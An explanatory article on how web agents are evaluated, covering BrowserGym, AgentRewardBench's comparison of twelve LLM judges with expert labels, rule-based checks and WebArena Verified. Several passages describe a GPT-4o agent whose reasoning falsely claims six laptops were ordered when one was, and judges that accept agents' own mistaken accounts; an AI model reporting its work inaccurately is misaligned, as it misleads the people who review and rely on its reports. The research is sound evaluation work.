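# AgentRewardBench and BrowserGym: Siva Reddy's group on how web agents are judged

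## BrowserGym and the standardizing of web agent tests, 2024

A web agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that carries out a user's task in a web browser. It reads pages, clicks, types into fields and usually reports back at the end. For example, a user might ask it to order six standard laptops from the company's online catalog, with Adobe Acrobat and Photoshop installed. The agent has to find the catalog, open the laptop's page, set the quantity, tick two boxes and submit the order. Researchers call the full record of one attempt a trajectory. It consists of the pages the agent saw, the reasoning it wrote and the actions it took.

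Most agents read a page's accessibility tree, a structured text description of its elements made for screen readers, rather than the page as a person sees it. In the tree for the laptop form, one line describes a drop-down named "Quantity" with the value 1, and each number on the menu has its own line below that.

De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, gave this task to two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed it, though its first click on a checkbox failed and it had to try the label instead. GPT-4o tried to click the "6" on the quantity menu, but the click failed because the menu needs a separate command for selecting an option. In its next step, GPT-4o reasoned as if the quantity were six, and it then ordered only one laptop. Its trajectory looks successful to a hasty reader, so a person or program judging it has to check the quantity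 ordered.

Siva Reddy, who works at McGill University, the Montreal AI institute Mila and ServiceNow Research, leads a group that studies how to make such judgments. The group did only a small part of the work on BrowserGym, the system that ran the laptop errand. Researchers at ServiceNow, a company that sells workplace software, led the project. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrowserGym in March 2024, along with a set of office tasks; Reddy is not an author of that paper. The ecosystem paper followed in December 2024, led by ServiceNow's Maxime Gasse and Alexandre Lacoste. It credits Reddy as one of five affiliated advisers and Xing Han Lù, of McGill and Mila, as one of five benchmark contributors. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the journal version (de Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2025).

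### One interface for many tests

By 2024 there were many web agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and each had its own code. To test an agent on a second benchmark, a researcher had to install another setup, convert the data and adapt the agent by hand. Results were also harder to compare between papers. On WebArena, a benchmark of everyday website tasks, Drouin and colleagues reached 23.5% with GPT-4o, while the benchmark's own paper had reported 14.4% with GPT-4. Readers can't tell from these two figures how much of the gain came from the newer model and how much from the different software around it.

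BrowserGym runs the benchmarks through the same loop, which it takes from Gym, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning. The environment supplies an observation, and the agent returns an action. BrowserGym executes the action in a real Chromium browser through the automation library Playwright, and the environment then supplies a reward and the next observation. This is formally a partially observable Markov decision process, because the agent sees the current page but not the whole state of the site behind it. The agent must therefore keep its own notes on anything it needs from earlier pages, such as a price.

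Each observation contains the user's goal or chat messages, the list of open tabs, and the current page in three forms: its full internal structure (the DOM), its accessibility tree, and a screenshot. The agent's designer chooses which to use. A strong reason to prefer the tree is that it is shorter. De Chezelles and colleagues put it at sometimes more than 100,000 tokens (word pieces), compared with more than a million for the raw page code.

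BrowserGym also gives every element on the page a unique identifier, the *bid*, and writes it into both the DOM and the accessibility tree. An agent can then upvote a certain forum post with `click("169")`. In raw Python, it would have to find the form that contains the text "17705" and click the first button inside it, which takes some knowledge of how the page is built.

Raw Python is still the underlying action language, and researchers can let the agent use it directly. But it allows anything Playwright can do, including actions that are unsafe to allow an untrusted program to take on one's machine. By default, BrowserGym therefore accepts only a list of high-level commands (click, fill, select an option, go back, send the user a message, declare the task infeasible) and translates them into code itself. If a command fails, the next observation includes the error message, as it would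 have after GPT-4o's click on the "6".

A benchmark designer defines a task with two methods. The first, `setup()`, brings the browser to the starting point, logging in and creating records where necessary, and returns the goal. The second, `validate()`, runs after every action. It can inspect the page, the chat or the site's database, and it returns a reward and a flag for whether the task is over. The original March 2024 version also had a cleanup function and an optional `cheat()` function, which solved the task with a fixed script to prove that it could be solved.

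### What `validate()` can get wrong

In the ecosystem paper's toy example, `setup()` opens Google and returns a question asking what year Einstein was born. After the agent's first message, `validate()` ends the task and gives a reward if the message contains "1879".

This is a rule-based check, a program written for a task that decides success by comparing the answer, the address or the site's state with a fixed expectation. It costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it can misjudge answers. If it looks for the characters "1879", it will pass the wrong answer "Einstein was born in 1880, not 1879" and fail the correct answer "Eighteen seventy-nine".

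Precision and recall measure how often each mistake happens. Precision is the share of trajectories marked successful that were successful. Recall is the share of successful trajectories that the check marked successful. Say ten agents answer the Einstein question and six are right, four in digits and two in words. One of the four wrong answers mentions 1879 in order to reject it. The check passes that answer and the four correct ones in digits, so its precision is 4/5, or 80%. It passes four of the six correct answers, so its recall is 4/6, or 67%.

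The benchmark would report a success rate of 50%, where the truth is 60%. In general,

reported rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision.

Wrong passes raise the score and wrong failures lower it, so the score can be about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. That may not matter much for a leaderboard, but it matters a good deal to anyone who uses individual verdicts, for instance to select good trajectories for training.

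Drouin and colleagues use a check much like the toy one in WorkArena's dashboard tasks, where the agent reads figures off a chart and the check tests whether its reply contains the key numbers and labels. For questions about stored articles, they added lists of acceptable wordings, so that "85%" and "8.5 out of 10" both count for "8.5/10". Such a list raises recall only as far as its writer can guess what agents will write. Checks on a site's state are more reliable. For catalog orders, WorkArena queries the database for the right items in the right amounts, so an order for one laptop fails if the task called for six, however confident the agent's reasoning is.

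The alternative is an LLM judge, a large language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent succeeded. It can accept "eighteen seventy-nine" without anyone having planned for that answer, but it can also make mistakes of its own. [AgentRewardBench](#), which Reddy's group released in April 2025, measured both methods against human experts.

BrowserGym supports both kinds, because it takes over whatever each benchmark already used:

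- **MiniWoB** has 125 toy tasks on single pages, such as clicking the right button, and a script in the page checks each one.
- **WebArena** has 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Its rules compare page content, addresses or the agent's message with a reference, either exactly or by asking GPT-3.5 whether two answers mean the same.
- **VisualWebArena** adds 910 tasks that depend on images ("find a pair of shoes that looks like this"), and a small vision model helps with the matching.
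- **WorkArena** has 33 office tasks on ServiceNow's platform, which its designers call level 1 (L1). **WorkArena++** chains such tasks into longer jobs at two harder levels, L2 and L3. Both rely on database queries and scripts in the page.
- **AssistantBench** asks 214 time-consuming questions about the open web. The answers to its test questions are secret, so researchers submit predictions for scoring.
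- **WebLINX**, by Lù, Zdeněk Kasner and Reddy, is a static dataset. The agent predicts one action at a time and earns credit for matching what a human did.

Two agents that run on WebArena through BrowserGym get the same pages, commands and checks, so their scores are comparable. The shared interface does not correct faulty checks, however, and a check that rejects a correct answer will reject it from either agent.

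### AgentLab and repeatable runs

The ecosystem paper pairs BrowserGym with AgentLab, a toolkit for running experiments. AgentLab can run up to 20 tasks in parallel on a laptop, and it restarts those that crash. WebArena allows only two to four tasks at once, because its tasks share a site and one agent's changes can spoil another's task. A viewer called AgentXRay shows the observation, prompt and action at each step of a trajectory. A reproducibility journal logs scores with software versions and dates, and a public leaderboard has a column for results that other people reproduced. AgentLab can also replay an old run's actions and show where the new prompts differ from the old ones.

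Runs are still not fully repeatable, and de Chezelles and colleagues list the reasons. Companies update commercial models without notice, even under a fixed version name. Live websites change their layout, show different advertisements and adapt to the visitor's language and time zone, and some block automated visitors. Pages also render differently across browsers and operating systems. The researchers are less concerned about randomness in the model itself, since it averages out over many tasks.

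### Six models on six benchmarks

To demonstrate the system, the team ran one agent design, GenericAgent, with six language models. GenericAgent reads the accessibility tree, reasons in writing before each action and can refer back to its earlier reasoning. It gets four tries at producing a command the software can parse. It received screenshots only on VisualWebArena, so the three models without image input were not tested on that benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard errors (WebLINX scores partial matches instead).

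| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1 Mini | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | 69.8 ± 1.8 | 63.8 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.9 | 64.6 ± 1.9 | 57.6 ± 2.0 | 56.6 ± 2.0 |
| WorkArena L1 | 56.4 ± 2.7 | 45.5 ± 2.7 | 56.7 ± 2.7 | 43.3 ± 2.7 | 27.9 ± 2.5 | 27.0 ± 2.4 |
| WorkArena L2 | 39.1 ± 3.2 | 8.5 ± 1.8 | 14.9 ± 2.3 | 7.2 ± 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 1.3 ± 0.7 |
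| WebArena | 36.2 ± 1.7 | 31.4 ± 1.6 | 28.6 ± 1.6 | 24.0 ± 1.5 | 18.4 ± 1.4 | 17.4 ± 1.3 |
| VisualWebArena | 21.0 ± 1.3 | 26.7 ± 1.5 | – | – | – | 16.9 ± 1.2 |
| AssistantBench | 5.2 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 6.9 ± 2.2 | 3.9 ± 1.0 | 2.8 ± 1.1 | 2.1 ± 1.0 |
| WebLINX | 13.7 ± 0.6 | 12.5 ± 0.6 | 12.5 ± 0.6 | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 8.9 ± 0.5 | 11.6 ± 0.6 |

On WorkArena L3, the hardest level, Claude solved 0.4% of tasks and the other models tested solved none. The team did not test the weakest models on this level, to save money. Claude's runs cost about $895, excluding VisualWebArena.

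The largest gap was on WorkArena L2, where Claude scored 39.1% and GPT-4o scored 8.5%, a difference of more than eight times its standard error. The paper offers Anthropic's specific training for computer use as one possible explanation. On WebArena, Claude's lead of 36.2% to 31.4% is about twice its standard error, which is only suggestive evidence of a difference. These standard errors reflect only random variation in tasks and runs, so they don't account for a check that wrongly fails the same correct answer every time.

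GPT-4o scored 31.4% on WebArena, up from 23.5% in an earlier test with a very similar agent and an older version of the model. Better reasoning could explain the rise, but so could leakage, since the benchmarks were public and parts of them may have entered the training data. On AssistantBench, GenericAgent, a general design poorly suited to long searches, scored 6.9% at best, far below the 27% that then led that benchmark's own leaderboard.

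### BrowserGym scores in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, jaiswala updated those numbers in *new-results*, a submission to the BrowserGym leaderboard that ran GenericAgent with newer models. GPT-5 scored 69.4 ± 3.0% on WorkArena L2 and 11.5 ± 2.1% on L3, on which every model had failed the year before. The submission marks the L3 run as a departure from the standard protocol. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44.6 ± 2.5% on WebArena.

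In April 2026, Lù and Reddy ran Google's Gemini models through the same agent design in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, a paper mainly about training small agents. On the 381 WebArena tasks that BrowserGym sets aside for testing, Gemini 3 Pro solved 51.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.8%, compared with 36.0% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's old runs. The best score under one protocol therefore rose by almost 18 points in about a year and a half. Lù and Reddy note that the old runs used an earlier version of BrowserGym, which may account for a little of the difference.

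WorkArena L2 has held up less well as a benchmark. Its task settings changed between versions, and only 147 of the 185 test tasks match the old ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.0% on it, and all eleven models that Lù and Reddy tested scored zero on the 57 dashboard tasks. Those tasks may just be very hard, but a fault in the check or the setup would also give all zeros.

The newest GenericAgent scores come from a different benchmark, *WebArena-Pro*. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), with Reddy as a senior author, released its 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications in November 2026. The best GenericAgent runs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, solved 30.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex each solved 62.3%. Both the models and the software around them differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of either alone.

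Other comparisons show that the same model can score very differently depending on the surrounding software, or harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that Gemini 3 Pro's WebArena scores ranged from 51.2% in BrowserGym to 71.6% in OpAgent, a system of several cooperating agents. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks of collecting and presenting knowledge. The model's full-success rate was 2.7 points higher in Perplexity's Comet browser than in BrowserGym, and its scores on three other measures were 19 to 28 points higher. BrowserGym scores are best used to compare models under one plain harness, and they can be well below what a model achieves in a better one.

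Developers sometimes change the checks too. For the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), Qwen's developers checked WebArena's reference answers by hand and corrected the faulty scripts before testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.3% in their setup, against 53.8% in BrowserGym. The 11.5-point difference presumably comes partly from the different harness and partly from correct answers that the original rules had marked as failures.

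## AgentRewardBench and its test of LLM judges, April 2025

Researchers relied on LLM judges well before anyone had carefully compared the judges' verdicts with people's. They used judges to score agents on live websites, where nobody had written a rule for checking each task, and to select trajectories for training new agents. An agent trained this way also learns from trajectories that the judge passed by mistake.

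In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one of the earlier judges and tested it on a GPT-4 agent's WebArena runs, counting how often it agreed with the benchmark's own rules. With GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, the judge agreed on 80.6% of runs. A second version, in which a small vision model describes the screenshot and GPT-4 judges from the description, agreed on 82.1%.

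This test treats the rules' verdicts as correct, so a judge loses a point when it accepts a correct answer that a rule rejects. Pan and colleagues read a sample of the GPT-4 judges' errors and attributed about 30% of them to ambiguity in the task or in what counted as success.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when most runs fail. By WebArena's rules, this agent succeeded on about 14% of tasks. A judge that marked every run a failure would therefore have agreed with the rules about 86% of the time, more often than either real judge, without identifying any successful run.

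The real judges were still useful. When the agent retried the tasks that GPT-4V had marked as failures, its success rate rose by up to 29% in relative terms. In another experiment, on 52 iPhone tasks, the team trained an agent only on steps that a judge had approved, and its successes rose from 8 to 14. Training on all the steps raised them to 11. It was still unknown how many of the runs that a judge passed had actually succeeded.

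### The runs and the expert labels

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) used human experts' judgments as the standard instead of the rules. They released the benchmark in April 2025 and published the paper at COLM, a conference on language modeling. The benchmark has 351 tasks: 100 each from WebArena and VisualWebArena, 33 each from AssistantBench and WorkArena, and 85 from WorkArena++.

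GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B attempted the tasks through BrowserGym and AgentLab. Llama can't read images, so the team didn't run it on VisualWebArena, which explains nearly all of the difference between the 1,404 possible trajectories and the 1,302 in the dataset. The team used 196 of these to develop judges and tested the judges on the other 1,106.

Six experts who knew the tasks reviewed the trajectories and answered three questions about each:

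- Did the agent accomplish the user's goal?
- Did it take unnecessary actions that could have side effects?
- Did it repeat itself without making progress?

The last two matter because an agent can succeed and still make unwanted changes, such as altering a setting the user never mentioned.

Usually one expert labelled each run. AgentRewardBench reports 89.3% agreement between annotators on success, measured only on GPT-4o's WebArena runs. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, counted 84 runs in the test set with two sets of labels, so the experts agreed on 75 of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78. That is good agreement, but it may not hold for VisualWebArena, where annotators have to compare pictures, or for the long office tasks in WorkArena++.

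Some evidence suggests that the labels are too generous. An expert rechecked 30 completed runs for *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), all of which the AgentRewardBench annotators had marked successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 runs, the true share of such errors could be from about 14% to 44%, and the expert could also be wrong. If many of these labels are wrong, the judges' real precision is lower than the published figures.

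### How each judge reads a trajectory

Accessibility trees are too long for a judge to read every page of a 20-step run. Each judge works from a shortened version and can only catch mistakes visible there.

**AER**, the judge by Pan and colleagues, gets the user's request, the list of actions, the final screenshot and the agent's reply. AgentRewardBench tests it both with the screenshot (AER-V) and with a written description of the screenshot (AER-C). In the original work, the model that wrote the descriptions wasn't given the user's request. When it was given the request, it tended to describe things relevant to the task that weren't on the page.

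Pan and colleagues left out earlier screenshots because they didn't help in preliminary tests. The models of the time may not have been able to make good use of them. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced a later judge, found that AER's agreement with people fell on longer trajectories, since a final screenshot can't show whether the agent skipped a step.

**The judge in *NNetNav*** (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) scores a whole run from 1 to 5, using a language model's one- or two-sentence descriptions of how each action changed the page. The judge isn't shown the pages themselves, so it can't catch details that the descriptions leave out.

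Murty and colleagues built this judge to help collect training data. An agent explores a website without a set task, and every few steps a model writes an instruction that might fit the agent's actions so far. If the judge gives that pairing a low score, the exploration stops. Otherwise the system saves the instruction and actions as a demonstration. They collected more than 10,000 demonstrations this way. After a small Llama model was trained on the ones from WebArena's sites, its WebArena score rose from 1.0% to 16.3%.

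The scoring instructions are lenient, however. Only a run with no errors can score 5, but a run can score 4 if "the task was more than 70% completed". A threshold of 4 therefore accepts some unfinished runs. That is reasonable for deciding whether to keep exploring, but an expert asked whether the task succeeded would fail those runs.

**The simplified judge** is the team's own design. It receives the goal, the agent's actions and written reasoning, and the last page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree. It answers all the questions in one response. Five models used the tree and four used the screenshot. Together with AER-C, AER-V and NNetNav, that makes 12 judges.

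### Twelve judges against the experts

The table gives each judge's results on the question of success. The last column is recall divided by precision.

| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Recall ÷ precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AER-C (description) | 67.7 | 71.9 | 1.06 |
| AER-V (screenshot) | 67.6 | 71.5 | 1.06 |
| NNetNav | 52.5 | 82.4 | 1.57 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tree | 68.8 | 81.6 | 1.19 |
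| GPT-4o, tree | 69.8 | 83.1 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o Mini, tree | 61.5 | 86.1 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, tree | 67.7 | 79.0 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, tree | 64.3 | 89.8 | 1.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o, screenshot | 68.1 | 80.3 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o Mini, screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, screenshot | 64.5 | 86.1 | 1.33 |

No judge reached 70% precision. GPT-4o with the tree came closest, at 69.8%, only 0.4 points ahead of Claude with a screenshot. Each judge marked a few hundred runs as successful, so the standard error on its precision is two or three points, which is too large to establish which of the top judges is best. NNetNav's judge is clearly worse, since nearly half of the runs it passed were failures.

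A precision of 69.8% means that about 30% of the runs the judge marked successful were failures, not that the judge was wrong about 30% of all runs. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 300 succeed. With GPT-4o's figures, the judge passes 249 of the 300 successes and 108 of the 700 failures. It misjudges 159 runs in total (51 missed successes and 108 wrong passes), so it is right about 84% of the time. But someone who collects the 357 runs it passed gets 108 failures.

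A judge that received both the accessibility tree and the screenshot did no better than one that received only the screenshot. The extra text may distract the model from the few details that matter for the judgment.

Precision varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Judge | AssistantBench | VisualWebArena | WebArena | WorkArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tree | 77.8 | 63.0 | 70.2 | 94.6 | 63.0 |
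| AER-V | 83.3 | 61.2 | 67.6 | 96.4 | 59.3 |

GPT-4o was ahead on three benchmarks and AER-V on the other two, and none of the 12 judges was best on all five. The AssistantBench column deserves little weight, because agents rarely succeeded there and the judges passed very few runs. A precision of 83.3% could come from 5 correct passes out of 6, and one more wrong pass would lower it to 71%.

The gap in precision between WorkArena and WorkArena++ is large, even though both use the same office software. Part of it probably arises because agents succeed much more often on WorkArena's single tasks than on the chained jobs of WorkArena++, and precision depends on the agent's success rate as well as on the judge. For example, a judge that recognizes 83% of successes and wrongly passes 15% of failures has a precision of 85% if half of all runs succeed. If only 15% succeed, its precision falls to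 49%, because there are many more failures for it to pass by mistake.

The same arithmetic may explain why the judges' best precision on side effects was only about 14%. Side effects were uncommon. If 5% of runs had one, a judge that caught 80% of them and raised a false alarm on 25% of the other runs would have a precision of 14%. Side effects are also harder to identify, since the judge has to decide which actions were unnecessary and what they might have changed. Repetition is easier to see in a list of actions, and the judges detected it well. At 14% precision, a developer checking whether an agent is doing damage would have to review about seven alarms to find one real case.

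### How far a judge inflates the score

The last column of the first table shows how much each judge would distort an agent's overall success rate. A judge passes a number of real successes equal to recall × the number of real successes. Those make up a share of everything it passes, and that share is its precision. So

runs passed = real successes × recall ÷ precision,

and dividing both sides by the number of runs gives

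measured success rate = true success rate × recall ÷ precision.

For GPT-4o with the tree, recall divided by precision is 0.831 ÷ 0.698, or about 1.19, so the judge inflates the success rate by about a fifth. An agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks would appear to succeed on about 36%, or on 47% with NNetNav's judge. All 12 judges have higher recall than precision, so they all overstate success, while the benchmarks' own rules understate it.

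AER estimates the average score more accurately than GPT-4o with the tree, inflating it by only 6%, even though GPT-4o's individual verdicts have better precision and recall. AER misses more real successes, and these misses cancel out most of its wrong passes.

Dividing a judge's scores by 1.19 doesn't reliably correct them, because the judge doesn't treat every agent alike. Li went back to the released verdicts and found that the GPT-4o judge passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. Suppose two agents both succeed on 30% of tasks, and the judge recognizes 83% of each agent's successes. The first agent would score 28% at the lower rate of wrong passes, and the second would score 37% at the higher rate, a nine-point gap between two equally good agents.

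An error like this can change which agent ranks first. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first on AgentRewardBench under the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranks first under the GPT-4o Mini judge's labels. GPT-4o and the judge are both OpenAI models, but one such case is weak evidence of favoritism.

### Why precision came first

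Lù and colleagues treat precision as the main measure, mostly because developers may train agents on the runs a judge passes. An agent trained on a failed run that the judge passed learns to repeat the failure. When the judge misses a success, the developer loses only one example and can usually generate more.

This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker on hard tasks. If an agent solves only one task in fifty, each success is valuable, and a judge that rejects a quarter of them discards useful training data. The judge probably also misses unusual solutions more often than obvious ones, so an agent trained on the runs it accepts would see too few of the unusual ones. Precision alone can also favor an extremely cautious judge, because a judge that passes a single run and gets it right has a precision of 100%.

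For retries, the priority may even be reversed. Pan and colleagues found in a preliminary study that wrongly failing a run did more harm than wrongly passing one, because an agent that has to redo a task it had completed nearly always fails the second time, while an agent whose failed run is passed only loses the chance to try again. Anyone comparing agents needs both measures, as the inflation formula shows, and needs them for each agent separately.

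### Four ways judges go wrong

Lù and colleagues also read the judges' explanations to see what had gone wrong, and sorted the errors into four kinds.

A judge can miss a detail of the instruction. In one shopping task, the user asked the agent to buy a cereal. The agent put it in the cart but never bought it, and the judge passed the run. Almost everything the agent did was correct, and the last page shows the right product in the cart, but "buy" requires a completed order. NNetNav's scale makes this mistake especially likely, because finding the cereal and adding it to the cart could well count as 70% of the task.

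In a *mismatch with the page*, the judge's explanation doesn't fit what the page shows. Pan and colleagues had found a similar problem in their own judges. An agent tried and failed to fork a code project (make its own copy of it), and the site displayed an error message. All of their judges overlooked the message, even though it was in the final screenshot.

*Misunderstanding an action.* The judge sees what the agent clicked but mistakes the click's purpose or effect. This is easy to do from a list of commands. For example, clicking a button marked "Edit" only opens a form, and nothing changes until the agent saves it.

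*Accepting the agent's own account.* The simplified judge reads the agent's reasoning, and if the agent wrongly concludes that it has finished, the judge often agrees. GPT-4o's laptop order in BrowserGym shows how this could happen. The agent's reasoning gave a consistent but false account of six laptops, and a judge would have to check the quantity on the page to detect the error.

AER has some protection against this. It is given only the agent's actions and final reply, without the reasoning, and is instructed to disregard the reply when the task was to reach a page or change something. But when the task was to answer a question, it still needs the reply to check the answer. AER's precision is no better than the simplified judge's, so hiding the reasoning is not enough by itself.

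In his 2026 study, Li tested a narrower version of the idea on coding agents. He chose at random whether judges saw the agent's final message along with its code, expecting the message to make them accept more failed work. On average, it made no detectable difference. This result may not apply to web agents, because their step-by-step reasoning is much longer than a closing message, and their judges usually see only the last page of a run, while a judge of code sees the complete product.

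## Rule-based checks that miss successes, and their repair

Lù and colleagues also compared the benchmarks' own rules with the expert labels. The rules wrongly passed far fewer failed runs than any of the 12 LLM judges did, but missed many more successes.

### How a rule rejects good work

WebArena's designers wrote a check for each task, and BrowserGym runs it inside `validate()`. The simplest kind, string matching, compares the agent's final message with a reference answer. Lù and colleagues describe a case where the reference was "Acadia National Park" and the agent named the park in a full sentence. The rule marked the run as a failure because the answer didn't match the reference exactly.

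A looser rule could pass any message that contains the park's name. This would accept the full sentence, but also "It isn't Acadia National Park". Any rule that compares characters has to trade missed successes against false passes.

For navigation tasks, the rule compares the URL of the agent's final page with an expected URL. This can fail an agent that found the right content at a different URL, or that reached the right page and then clicked once more. For tasks that change a site, a program checks a page after the run for particular content, such as the text of a new forum post. It can miss a change the agent made in a valid but unexpected way.

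VisualWebArena adds image queries, in which a vision model answers a question about a picture on the page and the rule compares its answer with the expected one. A correct run can also fail the check because the vision model misreads the picture.

### The rules against the experts

Across AgentRewardBench, the rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The best judge's precision was 69.8%, and every judge had a recall of at least 71.5%.

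In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts with 300 real successes, the rules would pass 168 of the successes and 32 of the failures, so the measured success rate would be 20% instead of 30%. The GPT-4o judge would pass 108 failures. A developer collecting training examples would get a cleaner set from the rules than from the judge, but would lose 132 successful runs and could only use tasks for which someone has written a rule.

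By the inflation formula, the success rate under the rules is 0.559 ÷ 0.838, or about 67%, of the true rate. The gap was a little larger for GPT-4o on WebArena, where the experts judged 42.3% of its runs successful, compared with 25.6% under the rules.

Annotators may have wrongly labeled some of the missed runs as successes. The recheck of 30 runs described earlier suggested that AgentRewardBench's annotators were sometimes too generous, and a rule that correctly fails a mislabeled run has lower measured recall. But such labels would have to be very common to explain a recall of 55.9%, and the Acadia answer was plainly correct.

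By the experts' labels, about one in six of the rules' passes was also wrong, so a pass is good but not conclusive evidence of success.

On WorkArena the rules did much better, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 91.9%. Most of WorkArena's checks query the database, so the agent's phrasing matters less. The dataset had only 33 WorkArena tasks, and a larger sample would probably include a few failures that the rules count as successes. Still, these results suggest that the problem is more what a rule inspects than the use of rules itself.

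### A different ranking

The rules miss a larger share of some agents' successes than of others', so they change the ranking as well as lowering the scores. On both WebArena and WorkArena++, Qwen2.5-VL ranks above GPT-4o by the rules but below it by the expert labels.

Rule-based checks can rank a weaker agent above a stronger one if they underestimate the stronger agent's success rate by more. On WebArena, GPT-4o had a success rate of 42.3% according to experts but 25.6% according to the rule-based checks, about 61% of the expert figure. An agent that succeeded on 35% of tasks but kept 80% of that rate under the checks would score 28% and rank above GPT-4o. Differences in answer style could be enough to cause this, since an agent that replies in full sentences fails more exact string matches than one that replies with only a name.

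Each agent attempted at most 100 WebArena tasks, so the standard error of its success rate is around five points. The data therefore can't show which of the two agents is better in general. But both rankings come from the same runs, so the reversal is due to the verdicts, not to luck in the attempts.

The reversal on WorkArena++ is more surprising, because its checks also query the database. One possible reason is that its tasks chain several steps. If a check passed 91.9% of correct work at each step, and its misses were independent, it would pass only about 66% of correct five-step jobs.

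### WebArena Verified

ServiceNow responded to these faults with *WebArena Verified* (El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025). The team kept WebArena's copied websites but audited all 812 tasks, correcting faulty checks and clarifying ambiguous instructions. Christopher Pal co-wrote both this paper and AgentRewardBench.

Under the new scheme, the agent must finish with a reply in JSON, a standard data format. The agent reports the type of task it performed (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page), whether it succeeded, and any data it found. If the task was impossible, the agent gives a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of the general "N/A" that the original benchmark accepted.

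The check then converts each value to a standard form for its type, such as date, price or address, before comparing it. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of a task to find the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The software converts all of them to full lowercase names, so the answer passes, whereas plain string matching would have failed "Jan" and "Feb".

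The structured reply also prevents some wrong passes. In another of the guide's examples, a task asks for information, but the agent only opens the page that contains it. The original rule passed this run because it checked only the page. The new check fails it because the agent never reported the information.

For tasks that change a site, the paper describes checking the data stored on the site's server (its backend state). The released software checks a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site, using each request's address, method and response code. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* explains that checks on page structure break when a site's layout changes, while these requests stay more stable. Researchers can also use the recording to rescore an old run without restarting the websites.

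A successful response code alone wouldn't show that the agent had submitted the right data, since an order for one laptop and an order for six could get the same code. The options listed in ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* therefore include a check of the submitted data. By default, the address must match exactly and only the latest matching request counts.

El Hattami and colleagues report that their changes reduced false negatives (successes that a check marks as failures) by about 11% on the one baseline agent they evaluated. If that is a relative reduction, it is modest. Applied to AgentRewardBench's figures, it would lower the share of missed successes from 44% to about 39%, while a drop of 11 percentage points would lower it to 33%. The result may not hold for other agents, since one that already answered in the expected format would have had less to gain.

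Sources give two sizes for the Hard subset, a smaller set of difficult tasks meant to make testing cheaper. The paper gives 137 tasks and says the subset cuts evaluation cost by 83%, which fits 137 out of 812. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), the release page for the software, describes a dataset with a Hard subset of 258 tasks, which would cut the number of tasks by only 68%. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, so anyone reporting a "Hard" score should give the number of tasks.

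### What exact scoring costs

WebArena Verified uses no LLM judge, not even for the loose answer comparisons that the original benchmark gave to a language model. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* gives two reasons: verdicts no longer shift when someone changes the judge's prompt or the site's interface, and the same run always gets the same score. A developer who changes an agent slightly and sees its score move by two points can therefore rule out the judge as the cause. But a rule can also give the same wrong verdict every time, as the one that rejected the Acadia answer would have.

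ServiceNow had to change some of the tasks so that they could be scored exactly. In one original task, the agent had to list the main criticisms of a product and give the relevant sentences from its reviews. In the new version, it has to list the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check this easily, but the agent no longer has to decide what counts as a criticism, and it can ignore a complaint in a four-star review. Revisions like this make a benchmark more reliable partly by removing work that is hard to judge, though users will still ask agents to do it.

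The fixed answer format also has drawbacks. In the monthly orders task, the instruction now specifies a list of objects with a "month" field and a "count" field. Few users would ask for an answer this way, and an agent that finds the right numbers but mislabels a field can fail. ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON, which is probably true. The requirement is at least stated in advance, whereas the Acadia agent could not have known that a full sentence would fail.

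A more serious limitation is that many of the new checks require a particular browser request. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* with Baya, an agent that turns the user's instructions into a program and runs it through a prepared set of website commands. Baya can publish a forum post without submitting the form that a person would use, so the required request may be missing even though the post exists. The original check, which looked for the post itself, could have passed the run.

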